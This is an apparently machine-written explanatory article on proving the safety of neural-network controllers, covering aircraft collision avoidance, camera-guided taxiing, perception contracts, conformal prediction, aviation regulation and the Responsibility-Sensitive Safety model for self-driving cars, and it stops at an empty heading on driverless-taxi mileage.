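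Their method changes the system so that it rounds the state to a grid before running a network. Every state in a grid cell then leads to the same advisory, which can be found by running the network once, without analyzing its units. This works for a network of any size, as long as it has few inputs, so it would not be practical for networks that take camera images.

Most states never lead to a collision, so Bak and Tran started from collisions and worked backwards. They divided all states in which the aircraft are within 500 ft of each other at the same altitude into about 1.27 million pieces. For each piece, they calculated where the aircraft must have been one second earlier and kept only the states in which the networks would have given the advisory that leads to the collision. They repeated this second by second. If no earlier states remain, the collision cannot happen. If the search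 reaches a state in which the aircraft are more than 60,760 ft apart, it has found an encounter that begins normally and ends in a collision. They then replayed that encounter on the original networks without rounding. If the collision did not happen, they made the grid finer and tried again.

The search usually took less than a minute to find collisions that also occurred with the original networks. In one case, a slow aircraft flies at 114 ft/s while an intruder approaches from behind at 1,100 ft/s, about 61,500 ft away. If the slow aircraft continued straight ahead, the intruder would miss it by more than 4,000 ft. Instead, the networks advise a weak right turn for most of the next minute, which brings the aircraft back into the intruder's path. After 61 seconds, the two aircraft are 254 ft apart.

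Random simulation is slow to find such cases. Bak and Tran simulated 150 million random encounters in which the altitude difference stayed at zero, and about one in 88,000 ended in a collision. They simulated another 150 million in which the altitude difference changed, and about one in 21 million ended in a collision. The equipped aircraft was flying at 452 ft/s or less in all of these collisions, whereas the backward search found one at 964 ft/s.

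These results concern networks that approximate an early prototype of ACAS Xu, not the table itself. They also show how a system can improve average safety and still cause some collisions. Developers often evaluate a collision avoidance system by comparing the number of simulated collisions with and without it, so a network that prevents many collisions but causes a few new ones does well.

Many of the collisions involved a slow aircraft and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran restricted the speed of the equipped aircraft to between 1,000 and 1,200 ft/s. Using a finer grid, they checked 3.7 million cases in 32 minutes and proved that the system with rounding is safe in this speed range. For speeds between 950 and 1,000 ft/s, they found a case in which the original networks allowed a collision.

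The successful proof has a narrow scope, since 1,000 ft/s is about 1,100 km/h, faster than airliners cruise. It also covers an aircraft only if its system includes the same rounding step. The analysis checks for collisions only once per second. Two aircraft approaching head-on at 1,200 ft/s each cross the 1,000 ft width of the danger zone in about 0.4 seconds, so they could enter and leave it between two checks. Bak and Tran explain that they could extend the method to continuous time by enlarging the sets of states to cover the moments between checks.

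## Camera-guided aircraft: when the sensor input is an image

An ACAS Xu network receives five numbers, each with a physical meaning, so engineers can state the ranges over which a proof should hold. A network that steers by camera receives hundreds or millions of pixel values, and a pixel means almost nothing on its own. The usual test case for proofs about such networks is TaxiNet, which uses a camera on an aircraft's right wing to keep the aircraft on the runway centreline.

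The version in Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, is small. A Cessna 208B in a flight simulator rolls at 5 m/s along a runway at Grant County International Airport. Software crops each camera image, converts it to grey and shrinks it to 8 by 16 pixels. From these 128 brightness values, the network estimates p, the aircraft's distance from the centreline in metres, and θ, the angle between its heading and the runway in degrees. A fixed rule then sets the steering angle φ:

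φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ

If the network estimates that the aircraft is 5 m off the centreline and pointing straight down the runway, the rule steers it 3.7 degrees back towards the centreline. The specification requires the aircraft to move towards the centreline and never leave the runway, whose edges are 10 m from the centreline.

### No formula for "a picture of this runway"

If each pixel has 256 levels of brightness, there are 256¹²⁸ possible images, or about 10³⁰⁸. Nearly all of them are random specks that no camera would record. Including them would make the proof fail, as the braking robot's proof did when its sensor could report any legal value. Even slightly altered runway images can make it fail. An earlier search cited by Katz and colleagues found sequences of small disturbances that made a network steer the aircraft off the runway.

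A useful proof needs an input envelope containing only the images that a camera could record from a given position. For a range sensor, the envelope can be "within 0.5 m of the true distance", but no known formula describes the equivalent set of images. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024) gives the example of proving that a network recognizes every image of a car 5 m ahead. Those images depend on the distance, but also on what the car looks like, the weather and whatever else is on the road.

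The number of inputs is a separate obstacle. Julian and Kochenderfer proved properties of collision avoidance networks by dividing the possible states into small cells. Even splitting the range of each of TaxiNet's 128 pixels in two would give 2¹²⁸ cells, or about 3 × 10³⁸.

Many researchers have settled for proving robustness instead. They take one image and prove that the estimate barely changes if every pixel gets slightly brighter or darker. Tools like those for ACAS Xu can do this for small networks. But a skid mark or a shadow changes a few pixels by a lot, so it falls outside the proof. Robustness also doesn't imply accuracy. A network that always reports "on the centreline" is perfectly robust, but it is wrong whenever the aircraft is off the centreline.

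### A second network in place of the camera

Katz and colleagues replaced the camera with a neural network that generates images. They trained a conditional generative adversarial network (cGAN) on 10,000 simulator images from a 200 m stretch of the runway, each with a known position and heading. The cGAN's generator turns a position, a heading and some random numbers into an image, and its discriminator classifies images as generated or from the simulator. Training continues until the generated images are hard to tell apart from the simulator images.

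This generator's two random numbers, called latent variables, represent whatever can change while p and θ stay the same, such as how much of a centreline dash is in view. Connecting the generator's output to TaxiNet's input gives one larger network with four inputs: p, θ and the two latent variables. The pixels become an internal layer, so nobody has to specify which pixel values are realistic.

The researchers could then use the cell method. They divided the states into 128 × 128 = 16,384 cells, each about 17 cm by half a degree. For each cell, a verifier found the smallest and largest steering angles the combined network could produce for any state in the cell and any latent values. The equations of motion then gave the cells the aircraft could reach next. In each time step Δt, p changes by vΔt sin θ and θ changes by (v/L)Δt tan φ, where v is the speed and L = 5 m is the distance between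 the front and back wheels.

If the aircraft starts on the runway with a heading error below 10 degrees, the reachable set shrinks within 16 seconds to a small region near the centreline and stays there. The analysis was inconclusive for aircraft that start close to the edge and point outwards, which probably do not have enough room to turn.

This guarantee covers every image that the generator can produce with latent values between −0.8 and 0.8. Katz and colleagues trained the generator with values between −1 and 1, but they narrowed the range because it often produced flawed images near −1 and 1. To apply the guarantee to a real aircraft, one has to assume that the generator can produce every image the camera will deliver.

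The researchers tested this assumption by searching, for each training image, for the closest image the generator can produce. The test showed that an alternative generator drew only the gaps between centreline dashes, so a proof using it would have left out most views of a dash. The better generator came close to the training images but did not reproduce them exactly, so strictly speaking the proof may not cover even those images. The researchers left other weather and times of day to future work.

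### From cGANs to world models

Later researchers have made these proofs tighter and the generators more accurate. Katz and colleagues rounded the reachable set outwards to whole cells after every step, so extra states accumulated. Cai and colleagues joined several steps of generator, controller and motion into one long network, so the verifier rounds less often. On the taxiing problem, the older method's final reachable set was 175% larger than theirs.

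They also introduced a harder problem, in which a car must brake for a stationary obstacle using a 32 by 32 pixel camera image. Distances up to 60 m and speeds up to 30 m/s form a grid of 10,000 cells. For grey images, their method reached no conclusion on 38% of the cells.

Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, used the same generator and resolved all 10,000 cells, proving 6,536 safe and finding a failure in each of the other 3,464. They combined simulation, which finds collisions quickly, with forward and backward searches through the reachable states. This took 1,043 hours of GPU time, nearly all of it on the previously unresolved cells.

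The number of failures overstates the network's faults, because in nearly a third of the starting states the obstacle is closer than the car's stopping distance and no controller could avoid it. In this model, full braking slows the car by about 7.9 m/s², so a car travelling at 30 m/s needs about 57 m to stop.

A cGAN's latent variables have no physical meaning, so nobody can say what weather or lighting the range from −0.8 to 0.8 represents. Akinwande and colleagues therefore also trained a "world model", an image generator whose latent variables are physical quantities such as the lighting, so that a proof can cover a stated range of conditions. For colour images, their model has 29,000 parameters, compared with 3.86 million for the earlier cGAN. Its images also matched new simulator images more closely, scoring 0.823 against the cGAN's 0.489 on a standard similarity measure where 1 means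 identical. With this model, they settled over 80% of the cells in 550 hours and had not yet analyzed most of the rest.

This result required replacing the benchmark's perception network with a simpler one. A trial limited to ten hours proved 120 cells safe with a simple network of 98,000 parameters, but only 10 with the original type, which has 1.73 million. The original type estimates distance with an average error of 17 cm, compared with 38 cm for the simple network. Engineers who need a proof may therefore have to choose the less accurate network.

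In *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) removed the latent variables, so each state produces exactly one image. They also trained the generator to reproduce the details that affect the controller's actions, rather than every pixel equally. On four control problems, their bounds on how well the system meets its specification were 1.9 to 69 times narrower than with a cGAN. Some of this gain comes from proving less, because a proof with one image per state doesn't cover changes in lighting.

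The more accurate generators make it more plausible that a proof applies to the real camera, but they do not establish that it does. Akinwande and colleagues trained and tested theirs on simulated images and acknowledge that "no formal guarantee relates the surrogate to the camera it replaces".

### Perception contracts

Sayan Mitra's group at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign avoids modelling images by using a perception contract, which is a stated bound on how far a perception component's estimate may lie from the true state. The 0.5 m limit on the braking robot's sensor error is one such contract, and the robot's proof would be the same whether the reading came from a laser or from a neural network processing a photograph.

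Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, give the general definition. Let R be a set of safe states that the system should never leave. The contract M assigns to each true state x a set M(x) of permitted estimates, and it must meet two conditions:

- Conformance: in every state x in R and every environment under consideration, the estimate lies in M(x).
- Correctness: from every state x in R, whichever estimate in M(x) the controller receives, the next state is also in R.

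Together, the conditions make R an invariant, so a system that starts in R never leaves it.

The error bound can depend on the state, which often allows a much less cautious controller. Suppose a camera replaces the robot's range sensor, and its error is at most 10% of the true distance. The robot needs 10 m to stop and travels 1 m between readings, so it may drive on only if the true distance is more than 11 m. A reading above 1.1 × 11 = 12.1 m guarantees this. If the designers used a single bound for the whole approach from 100 m, they would have to allow for an error of 10 m everywhere and brake at a reading of 21 m. With accurate readings, the robot would then stop 10 to 11 m short of the obstacle instead of 1 to 2 m.

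*Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* (Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues, 2025) reviews uses of this method for lane keeping, formation flight and automatic landing. In the landing study, researchers started with a wide range of conditions and worked out the contract the network could meet across all of them. If the aircraft was not provably safe under that contract, they narrowed the conditions and tried again. This gave them ranges of ambient light and sun angle in which the landing system is safe. These ranges form part of the system's operational design domain.

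The correctness proof doesn't depend on the network's internals, so the network can be as large as the designers like. But the proof doesn't show that the network satisfies the contract. Mitra and colleagues point out that network verifiers can't check this either, because the contract relates the network's output to the aircraft's true position, and verifiers relate it only to the input pixels. Researchers instead compare the network's estimates with the known positions for a set of simulated or recorded images.

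A contract can also help during operation. Suppose a car's camera estimates that the vehicle ahead is 30 m away, and the contract for fog allows that estimate whenever the true distance is between 22 and 33 m. The car can then behave as if the distance were 22 m. Miao and colleagues tested this idea on simulated cars that used YOLO to detect vehicles and LaneNet to detect lanes. In 45 scenarios where the original system had caused a safety violation, the correction prevented the violation in 33 and made journeys only 2.8% longer on average. They attribute the other 12 violations to conformance failures, in which the true state lay outside the range they had learned from data.

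Corina Păsăreanu's group applied similar reasoning to taxiing, but in the opposite direction. They left the camera and network out of the analysis and assumed that any estimate could occur at any time, rather than measuring the network's errors. A program then computed the weakest condition on the sequence of estimates that would keep the aircraft on the taxiway. Engineers can use this condition as a requirement when they train the network.

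Quanta Magazine's *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* reported in early 2024 that Sierra Nevada was testing the contracts' guarantees with a drone that lands on an aircraft carrier, and that Boeing planned to try them on an experimental aircraft. Boeing's Dragos Margineantu said that landing involves aligning with the runway and making sure it is clear. A numerical error bound suits alignment well, but it is harder to apply to obstacles because missing a vehicle on the runway is not a small error in a measured quantity.

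### Conformal prediction: a bound with a probability

Conformal prediction is a statistical method for calculating from data how large the bound in a contract should be. It requires no assumptions about how the network works or the shape of the error distribution.

Suppose engineers take 99 images from known positions and record the error of TaxiNet's position estimate for each. They sort the errors from smallest to largest, and the 95th is 0.8 m. The error on the next image then has at least a 95% chance of being 0.8 m or less.

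This bound works because the new error, when added to the 99 old ones, is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, provided all 100 come from the same distribution and their order carries no information. It exceeds the 95th smallest old error only if it ranks 96th or higher, which has a 5 in 100 chance. In general, with N calibration errors and an allowed failure probability of α, the bound is the calibration error with rank (N + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, call the required condition exchangeability, meaning that reordering the cases would not change their joint probability.

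The 95% is an average over calibration sets as well as new images. If engineers happen to draw 99 unusually easy images, their bound will fail more than 5% of the time, and they won't be able to tell from the data.

The amount of testing engineers can do also limits the method. The rank cannot be larger than N, so N must be at least 1/α − 1. For a failure probability of one in a billion, engineers would need at least 999,999,999 calibration images, and with that minimum the bound would be the largest error among them.

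A proof about the closed loop also needs a bound that holds for an entire run. If an aircraft taxis for a minute and takes 20 images a second, the error has 1,200 chances to exceed its bound. Limiting the total risk to 5% by dividing it equally among the images would require at least 23,999 calibration runs. Recording only the largest error in each run requires far fewer. With 99 runs, the 95th smallest of these largest errors bounds every error in a new run with a probability of at least 95%, even though successive images resemble each other.

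This bound is often too loose, because a large error at one moment determines the bound for the whole run. Geng, Waite and colleagues observe that errors depend strongly on the system's state, for instance because images blur at high speed. They divide the states into regions, derive a separate bound for each, and use these bounds to calculate the reachable set. They tested this on a simulated car climbing a hill using camera images and on a one-tenth-scale racing car using lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. In both cases, the reachable sets were significantly smaller than with a method that varies the bound over time.

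The system is then guaranteed to stay in the calculated set with at least the chosen probability, provided that new runs come from the same distribution as the calibration runs. That distribution depends on the controller. If engineers replace it with one that drives closer to the runway edge, the camera will record different views, and the errors from the calibration runs may no longer be representative.

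Mitra and colleagues also review another probabilistic method, used for taxiing, in which researchers count how often the network mistakes each position for another and build a Markov model from these frequencies. A program then calculates the probability that the aircraft eventually leaves the taxiway. This probability is a more direct measure of safety than an error bound, but it too depends on having representative images.

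### The same runway after snowfall

Suppose snow covers the centreline and makes TaxiNet's estimates wrong by up to 4 m. All three kinds of proof remain valid, but none applies to the aircraft. The generator cannot produce a snowy runway, the estimates no longer satisfy the contract, and the new errors do not come from the calibration distribution.

The methods differ in what engineers would need to find this out. With a generator, they can search across all positions for the image it can produce that is closest to the new one, without knowing where the aircraft is. A large gap between the two shows that the new image lies outside the proof. To check a contract, they need an independent measurement of the aircraft's position, such as a satellite fix, and to check a conformal bound they need a new set of runs in the snow.

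Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, propose measuring how well a safety guarantee carries over to a new environment. They first build a model with a range for each error probability and prove a limit on the chance of failure. They then collect data in the new environment and calculate how likely it is that the true error probabilities there fall within the model's ranges. For example, engineers might be 90% confident that the aircraft stays on the snowy runway in at least 99% of runs. If the snow has changed the errors a lot, the confidence drops, which is more informative than a guarantee that stops applying without warning. Engineers still have to collect data in the snow before they can calculate this confidence.

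### What aviation regulators ask for

TaxiNet cannot meet DO-178C's traceability requirements because the value of an individual weight in the network cannot be traced to any requirement. EASA is therefore preparing separate rules for machine learning. Its approach, called "learning assurance", covers the data and the training process as well as the finished network.

EASA has developed the approach in a series of concept papers. Issue 2, from March 2024, covers AI that assists people (Level 1) and AI that acts under human oversight (Level 2). On 10 November 2025, the agency published its first proposed regulation on AI, NPA 2025-07. According to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), it covers supervised and unsupervised learning at these two levels, and a second proposal, planned for 2026, will adapt the general framework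 to each area of aviation.

The rules are not yet in force. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the comment period closed in March 2026 and that EASA had not published its responses by 10 September. EASA (2026) released a draft of Issue 3 of the concept paper in June and took comments until 12 August. The draft adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and Level 3, in which people may be unable to intervene in real time. An aircraft that taxied itself under a pilot's supervision would probably belong to Level 2.

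In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) said it expects developers to declare the system's operating domain, show that their data represent that domain, test the system's robustness and monitor its performance in service. EASA does not ask for a formal proof in the paper.

SAE International and EUROCAE, which write technical standards for aviation, are also preparing an industry standard, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. They set up a joint committee to write it in 2019. EUROCAE opened a draft for public comment in August 2025, and in slides from that month the committee gave June 2026 as its target for publication (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025). But EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), published that June, still listed ED-324 as under development. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page lists several supporting reports scheduled for mid-2027,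 including one on reinforcement learning.

Formal methods could play a role in this framework but are not required. EASA and Collins Aerospace's *IPC Project ForMuLA* concluded that these methods can help assess a network's stability, its robustness and whether it behaves as intended, which could help meet some of the objectives in Issue 2. The report deliberately recommends no particular method or tool. Werner (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, notes that regulators have not yet said which methods would satisfy the objectives.

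Werner sees a further difficulty in translating an aircraft's operating conditions into conditions on the network and its data. For TaxiNet, "daylight, dry runway, visible markings" is easy to write in a manual. To use it in a proof, engineers would have to decide how worn a marking can be and still count as visible, then show that their images include markings that worn.

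## Self-driving cars: a proved rule for keeping a safe distance

Unlike the aircraft in the TaxiNet studies, which has the runway to itself, a self-driving car shares the road with drivers who may brake, swerve or run a red light, so it cannot drive in a way that rules out every crash. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) gives the example of a car surrounded by others on a busy highway. The car has nowhere to go if one of them swerves into it, and it could avoid ever being in this position only by staying in the parking lot.

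Three researchers at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems then owned by Intel, set out to prove a weaker property, that the car never causes a crash. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), turns the legal duty to take reasonable care into formulas. It covers five rules of ordinary driving: don't hit the car in front, don't cut in recklessly, don't insist on your right of way, take care where you can't see, and avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another.

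Their case against relying on road tests resembles the one from aviation. They want self-driving cars to be a thousand times safer than human drivers, who have a fatal accident about once in a million hours. Testing this would take about 30 billion miles, and any change to the planning software would mean starting again. They do not expect simulators to solve the problem. A new version of the software might occasionally make an odd manoeuvre that confuses human drivers, and a simulator that matched reality for the old version may not model their reactions correctly.

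### The minimum following distance

Suppose two cars drive one behind the other. In the worst case that RSS considers, the front car suddenly brakes hard. The rear car takes some time to respond, accelerates in the meantime, and then brakes only gently. The model uses these quantities:

- v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars.
- ρ is the rear car's response time, and a is its greatest acceleration during that time.
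- b_min is the braking rate that the rear car is sure to reach.
- b_max is the hardest braking that it expects from the front car.

The front car travels v_f²/2b_max before it stops. The rear car travels v_rρ + ½aρ² during its response time and reaches a speed of v_r + aρ, from which it needs another (v_r + aρ)²/2b_min to stop. The minimum safe distance is the difference between the two totals, or zero if the difference is negative:

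d_min = v_rρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/2b_min − v_f²/2b_max

Comparing the stopping points is enough because the front car brakes harder. Once the rear car is as fast as the front car, it will be the faster of the two until both have stopped, so the gap only shrinks from then on. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or when both cars have stopped.

Suppose both cars are driving at 20 m/s (72 km/h) when the front car brakes hard at 8 m/s². The rear car takes 0.5 seconds to respond, accelerating at 2 m/s² in the meantime, and then brakes gently at 4 m/s². It covers 10.25 m while it responds, reaches 21 m/s, and needs another 21²/(2 × 4) = 55.1 m to stop, for a total of 65.4 m. The front car stops after 20²/(2 × 8) = 25 m. The rear car must therefore stay at least 40.4 m behind, which is about two seconds at this speed.

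Most of this distance comes from the difference in braking. If the rear car could also be relied on to brake at 8 m/s², 12.8 m would be enough. If the front car could stop instantly, the rear car would need the full 65.4 m. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that drivers who treated every car ahead as stationary would bring normal traffic to a halt. They want regulators to choose the values, which could differ for wet or icy roads.

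The proof depends on this choice. If the front car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, it stops after 20 m, and the rear car hits it at about 6.3 m/s, even though the rear car kept its distance and responded exactly as the model requires. In 2022, the engineering association IEEE published IEEE 2846, a standard on the assumptions about other road users that safety models for automated driving should take into account. Agreeing on an assumption makes it easier to inspect, but a driver may still violate it.

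### The proof by induction

Under RSS, a situation is "dangerous" when the gap is smaller than d_min. The rear car may then accelerate at no more than a for ρ seconds. After that, it must brake at b_min or more until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. If the gap is still too small once it has stopped, it must stay stopped.

The proof divides the journey at a series of moments t₁, t₂, t₃, …, and shows that the gap is safe at each moment and that the rear car hits nothing in between. The car sets off at t₁, which it may do only if the gap is safe. Suppose the gap is also safe at some later moment tᵢ. If it stays safe for the rest of the journey, there is no crash, because the gap must become dangerous before the cars can touch.

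Otherwise, the gap shrinks to d_min at some point. The rear car then responds in the way assumed when d_min was calculated, so it does not reach the front car before the gap is safe again or the rear car has stopped. If the gap becomes safe again, that moment is the next one in the series. If the rear car stops, the next moment is when it sets off again, which it may do only with a safe gap. The argument then repeats, and it holds as long as the front car never reverses or brakes harder than b_max.

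The software can apply the rule to each car in traffic separately and obey the strictest limit. This works only because these limits never conflict. If RSS also required a car to speed up when another car approached fast from behind, the car might have to speed up and brake at the same time.

The model adds a minimum sideways distance, calculated in a similar way. Two cars can collide only if they are too close in both directions, so the required response depends on which distance became unsafe last. For example, when a car drifts towards one beside it, the two are already too close lengthwise, so the drifting car must stop moving sideways. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues extend the induction to these cases and to junctions, and conclude that no collisions occur if all road users follow the rules.

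Later researchers have checked parts of this argument more strictly. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) points out that the original rules are equations of motion and not statements in a formal logic, so nobody can derive their logical consequences. It restates them in deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission. Strauss and Mitsch (2023), in *Slow Down, Move Over*, proved the following rule in KeYmaera X, the theorem prover that Jeannin and colleagues used for ACAS X. Their invariant, with x for position, is:

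x_r ≤ x_f and x_r + v_r²/2b_min ≤ x_f + v_f²/2b_max

In words, the rear car is behind the front car, and would still be behind it if the front car braked hard to a stop and the rear car braked gently. Strauss and Mitsch also proved that this distance is the smallest possible, since some behaviour the model permits ends in a collision if the cars start even slightly closer together. They proved the same for two cars driving towards each other in one lane, but left the sideways rules to future work. A car can reverse its sideways motion without first coming to rest, so the lengthwise proofs are hard to adapt.

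### A proof about blame

A car that obeys RSS can still be in a crash, but the proof shows that it will not be responsible for one, where "responsible" means having failed to respond as the rules require. *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018) also calls avoiding every situation in which others could hit the car "neither meaningful nor possible", and describes the achievable guarantee as not causing a collision within the next second or two.

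Sometimes nobody in the crash is to blame. Suppose a self-driving car follows another 41 m behind at 20 m/s. At the last moment, the car ahead swerves around a stationary vehicle that the self-driving car could not see. The self-driving car now has perhaps 45 m to stop, but needs about 65 m if it can brake at only 4 m/s². RSS allowed it to assume that the driver ahead was keeping a safe distance from whatever was in front. That driver broke the rules but did not hit anything, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues concede that it is unclear whether someone who was not in the crash can be blamed for it.

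RSS needs such assumptions because a car that allowed for anything behind every obstruction could hardly move. A car waiting to join a main road, with its view blocked by a building, would have to allow for another vehicle approaching at any speed and would never pull out. RSS therefore lets the car assume a maximum speed for vehicles it cannot see.

The model treats pedestrians similarly. On a residential street, they have priority over cars. The model assumes that a pedestrian who is standing still may accelerate at up to 2 m/s² for half a second and then brake at the same rate. She covers at most 50 cm, so a car must be able to stop without coming within 50 cm of her. A child who chases a ball into the road and keeps running violates this assumption. On a road with a pavement, the car may assume that people stay on it. If someone steps out when the car is too close to stop, the car is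 not responsible for the collision under the model.

People who summarize the result can easily leave out this qualification. According to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026), RSS demonstrates that, under its assumptions, a self-driving car's planning decisions will "never lead to a dangerous situation". But as RSS defines the term, a car can enter a dangerous situation whenever another driver cuts in front of it, and much of RSS consists of rules for how the car should then respond.

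### When the sensors are wrong

The induction assumes that the car knows the positions and speeds of the vehicles around it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues deal with sensing errors separately, using probabilities. They call it a "miss" when the system mistakes a dangerous situation for a safe one, and a "ghost" when it mistakes a safe situation for a dangerous one. A ghost can also cause a crash, because the car may brake hard for no reason when another car is close behind.

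The target is fewer than one such error per billion hours, which is too rare to test directly. The proposed design uses three sensing subsystems built from different technologies, such as cameras, radar and lidar, and follows the majority. The majority misses a danger only if at least two subsystems miss it.

Suppose each subsystem has a probability of at most p of missing a danger in an hour, and any two of them miss one together at most c times as often as they would if their errors were independent. Each of the three pairs then fails together with probability at most cp², so the majority fails with probability at most 3cp². The same limit applies to ghosts, which gives 6cp² in total. If p is one in 100,000 and c is 1, the total limit is 0.6 failures per billion hours. Engineers would then need on the order of 100,000 hours of recordings to check each subsystem, instead of a billion hours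 to check the whole system.

The result depends heavily on c, which the paper argues should be small because the sensor types fail for different reasons. Bad weather affects cameras but hardly affects radar, while metal objects can interfere with radar but not cameras. Fog affects both cameras and lidar, but a camera tends to miss objects in fog, whereas lidar tends to report objects that aren't there because its pulses reflect off particles in the air.

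These reasons are plausible, but they do not establish a value for c, and Butler and Finelli's objection to redundant software applies here too. Suppose that one in every 1,000 misses by one subsystem coincides with a miss by another. Each pair then fails together once in 100 million hours, and the majority fails about 30 times as often as the target allows. Engineers would almost certainly see no joint failure in 100,000 hours of recordings, so the recordings that confirm p provide very little evidence about c.

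*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the model's logical foundations, cites an extension called PURSS that is meant to make the rules themselves account for uncertain perception.

### Ground robots that allow for sensor error

Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2017) did include sensor error in their proof. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* uses KeYmaera X and its predecessor KeYmaera to study a wheeled robot among moving obstacles. The proof assumes much less than RSS does about how others move, since an obstacle may go in any direction and change course at any time, as long as it stays below a known maximum speed.

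A robot cannot prevent every collision with a moving obstacle, because somebody may walk into the robot after it has stopped. The researchers therefore proved several properties of increasing strength. Under "passive safety", the robot is never moving when a collision happens. This still allows it to stop just around a corner, where a person has no time to avoid it. "Passive friendly safety" also requires the robot to leave others enough room to stop.

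The 2016 version of the paper gives a formula for each distance. Let the robot drive at 2 m/s, accelerate and brake at up to 2 m/s², and make a decision at least every 0.1 seconds. The people around it walk at up to 1.5 m/s, react within a second and then slow down at 1.5 m/s². The robot may choose to accelerate only if the nearest obstacle is farther away than this:

| Property | What the robot guarantees | Distance |
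|---|---|---|
| Static safety | It never hits an obstacle that stands still | 1.42 m |
| Passive safety | It has stopped before any collision with a moving obstacle | 3.22 m |
| Passive friendly safety | It also leaves moving obstacles enough room to stop | 5.47 m |

If the robot knows its position only to within 10 cm, the formula adds 10 cm to the distance. The researchers also proved passive safety with bounded errors in speed and with brakes that deliver less than the software commands. These bounds work like the perception contracts for camera-guided aircraft.

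They also proved "passive orientation safety" for a robot with a limited field of view. This property requires that the robot can always stop within the area it can see. If an obstacle from outside that area hits the robot, the obstacle is at fault, so this proof also divides responsibility for collisions.

Passive safety would not work for ordinary traffic. A car driving at 20 m/s that brakes at 8 m/s² needs 25 m to stop, and another vehicle at 20 m/s could cover 50 m in that time. The car would therefore have to stay at least 75 m away from every vehicle that could drive that fast, including those in the opposite lane, because the model allows any of them to turn towards it at any time. RSS permits much smaller gaps because it assumes that other drivers mostly keep to their lanes and brake within limits, but this assumption also makes its guarantee easier to break.

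### "Provably safe modulo assumptions"

In 2024, RSS became the test case in a dispute about whether proofs are useful in the physical world. David Manheim argued in a blog post, *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars*, that critics of provably safe AI underestimate it, and he proposed building a car's safety case in layers. The software would run on a verified kernel such as seL4. Engineers would measure how often the sensors fail, as they already do for other hardware. A neural network could drive the car, but a simple, verified program would block any command that violates RSS. Manheim stressed that this was a narrow claim about cars and not a solution to AI safety in general.

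The post originally stated that if other cars followed the law, cars obeying RSS would have accidents only if their sensors were wrong. One commenter called this obviously false, because the road may be slippery, the car may misread the layout of the road, and pedestrians do not follow RSS. A car could satisfy the model and still drive recklessly among people whose behaviour the model gets wrong. The commenter accepted that the proofs are valid in a simplified world, but thought the whole question was whether they apply to real roads.

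Manheim corrected the post to say that such cars would *cause* accidents only if their sensors were wrong, and added exceptions for pedestrians who jump out and for events such as lightning strikes. But he defended the aim, arguing that we call people safe drivers if they drive responsibly, even though somebody may still crash into them. He thinks that demanding that no harm ever occur around an AI system means asking for a system powerful enough to control everyone else.

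The correction brings the claim closer to what Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved. It does not address slippery roads, where a car that overestimates how hard it can brake can cause a crash even with perfect sensors. Manheim left such problems to conventional engineering analysis.

Tom Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher, made a more general objection in the comments. A car can be cautious only if its perception system can accurately estimate its own uncertainty. Engineers can measure this uncertainty from data for familiar objects, but the system also has to detect unfamiliar ones, which requires representing them differently from familiar ones. If a network represents an overturned white lorry in the same way as a bright sky, no later check on that representation can tell them apart. Dietterich believes nobody can guarantee that a network will represent every unfamiliar object differently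 from all familiar ones.

The same problem arises in predicting what others will do. Dietterich mentioned toddlers, deer, kangaroos and the new kinds of personal vehicle that companies keep introducing. He concluded that "safety in an open world cannot be proved" because a proof would require a system to quantify its own ignorance perfectly.

Manheim agreed with this as a general statement but denied that it affects the narrower goal of cars that don't cause accidents. He compared it to software security, where proving that a program has no memory errors is worthwhile even though a fraudster can still talk an employee into revealing a password.

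The comparison is only partly convincing, because the rule for following distance depends on the car detecting the vehicle ahead, while a proof about memory errors does not depend on how employees behave. A car that fails to recognize an overturned lorry can hit it and be to blame. Dietterich's argument leaves the theorem intact but undermines one of its premises, and the narrow claim depends on that premise as much as the broad one does.

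Dietterich suggested calling the field "provable safety modulo assumptions", stating every assumption openly, and measuring progress by how far researchers can reduce them. Manheim liked the idea and added "Modulo Assumptions" to the title of his post. Dietterich also recommended the work of the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, who treats safety as something an organization must maintain after a system enters service, by looking for anomalies and near misses, finding their causes and changing the design. In his summary, the biggest threat to this effort is often budget cuts, layoffs and staff turnover.

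## Driverless taxis: safety measured on the road instead of proved

Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, runs thousands of driverless taxis in US cities. It offers no proof that they behave correctly for every sensor input. Its main public evidence is a comparison of their crashes with those of human drivers, covering 271.3 million driverless miles up to the end of June 2026. That distance is more than enough to compare injury rates but too short to compare death rates.

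### How many miles are enough

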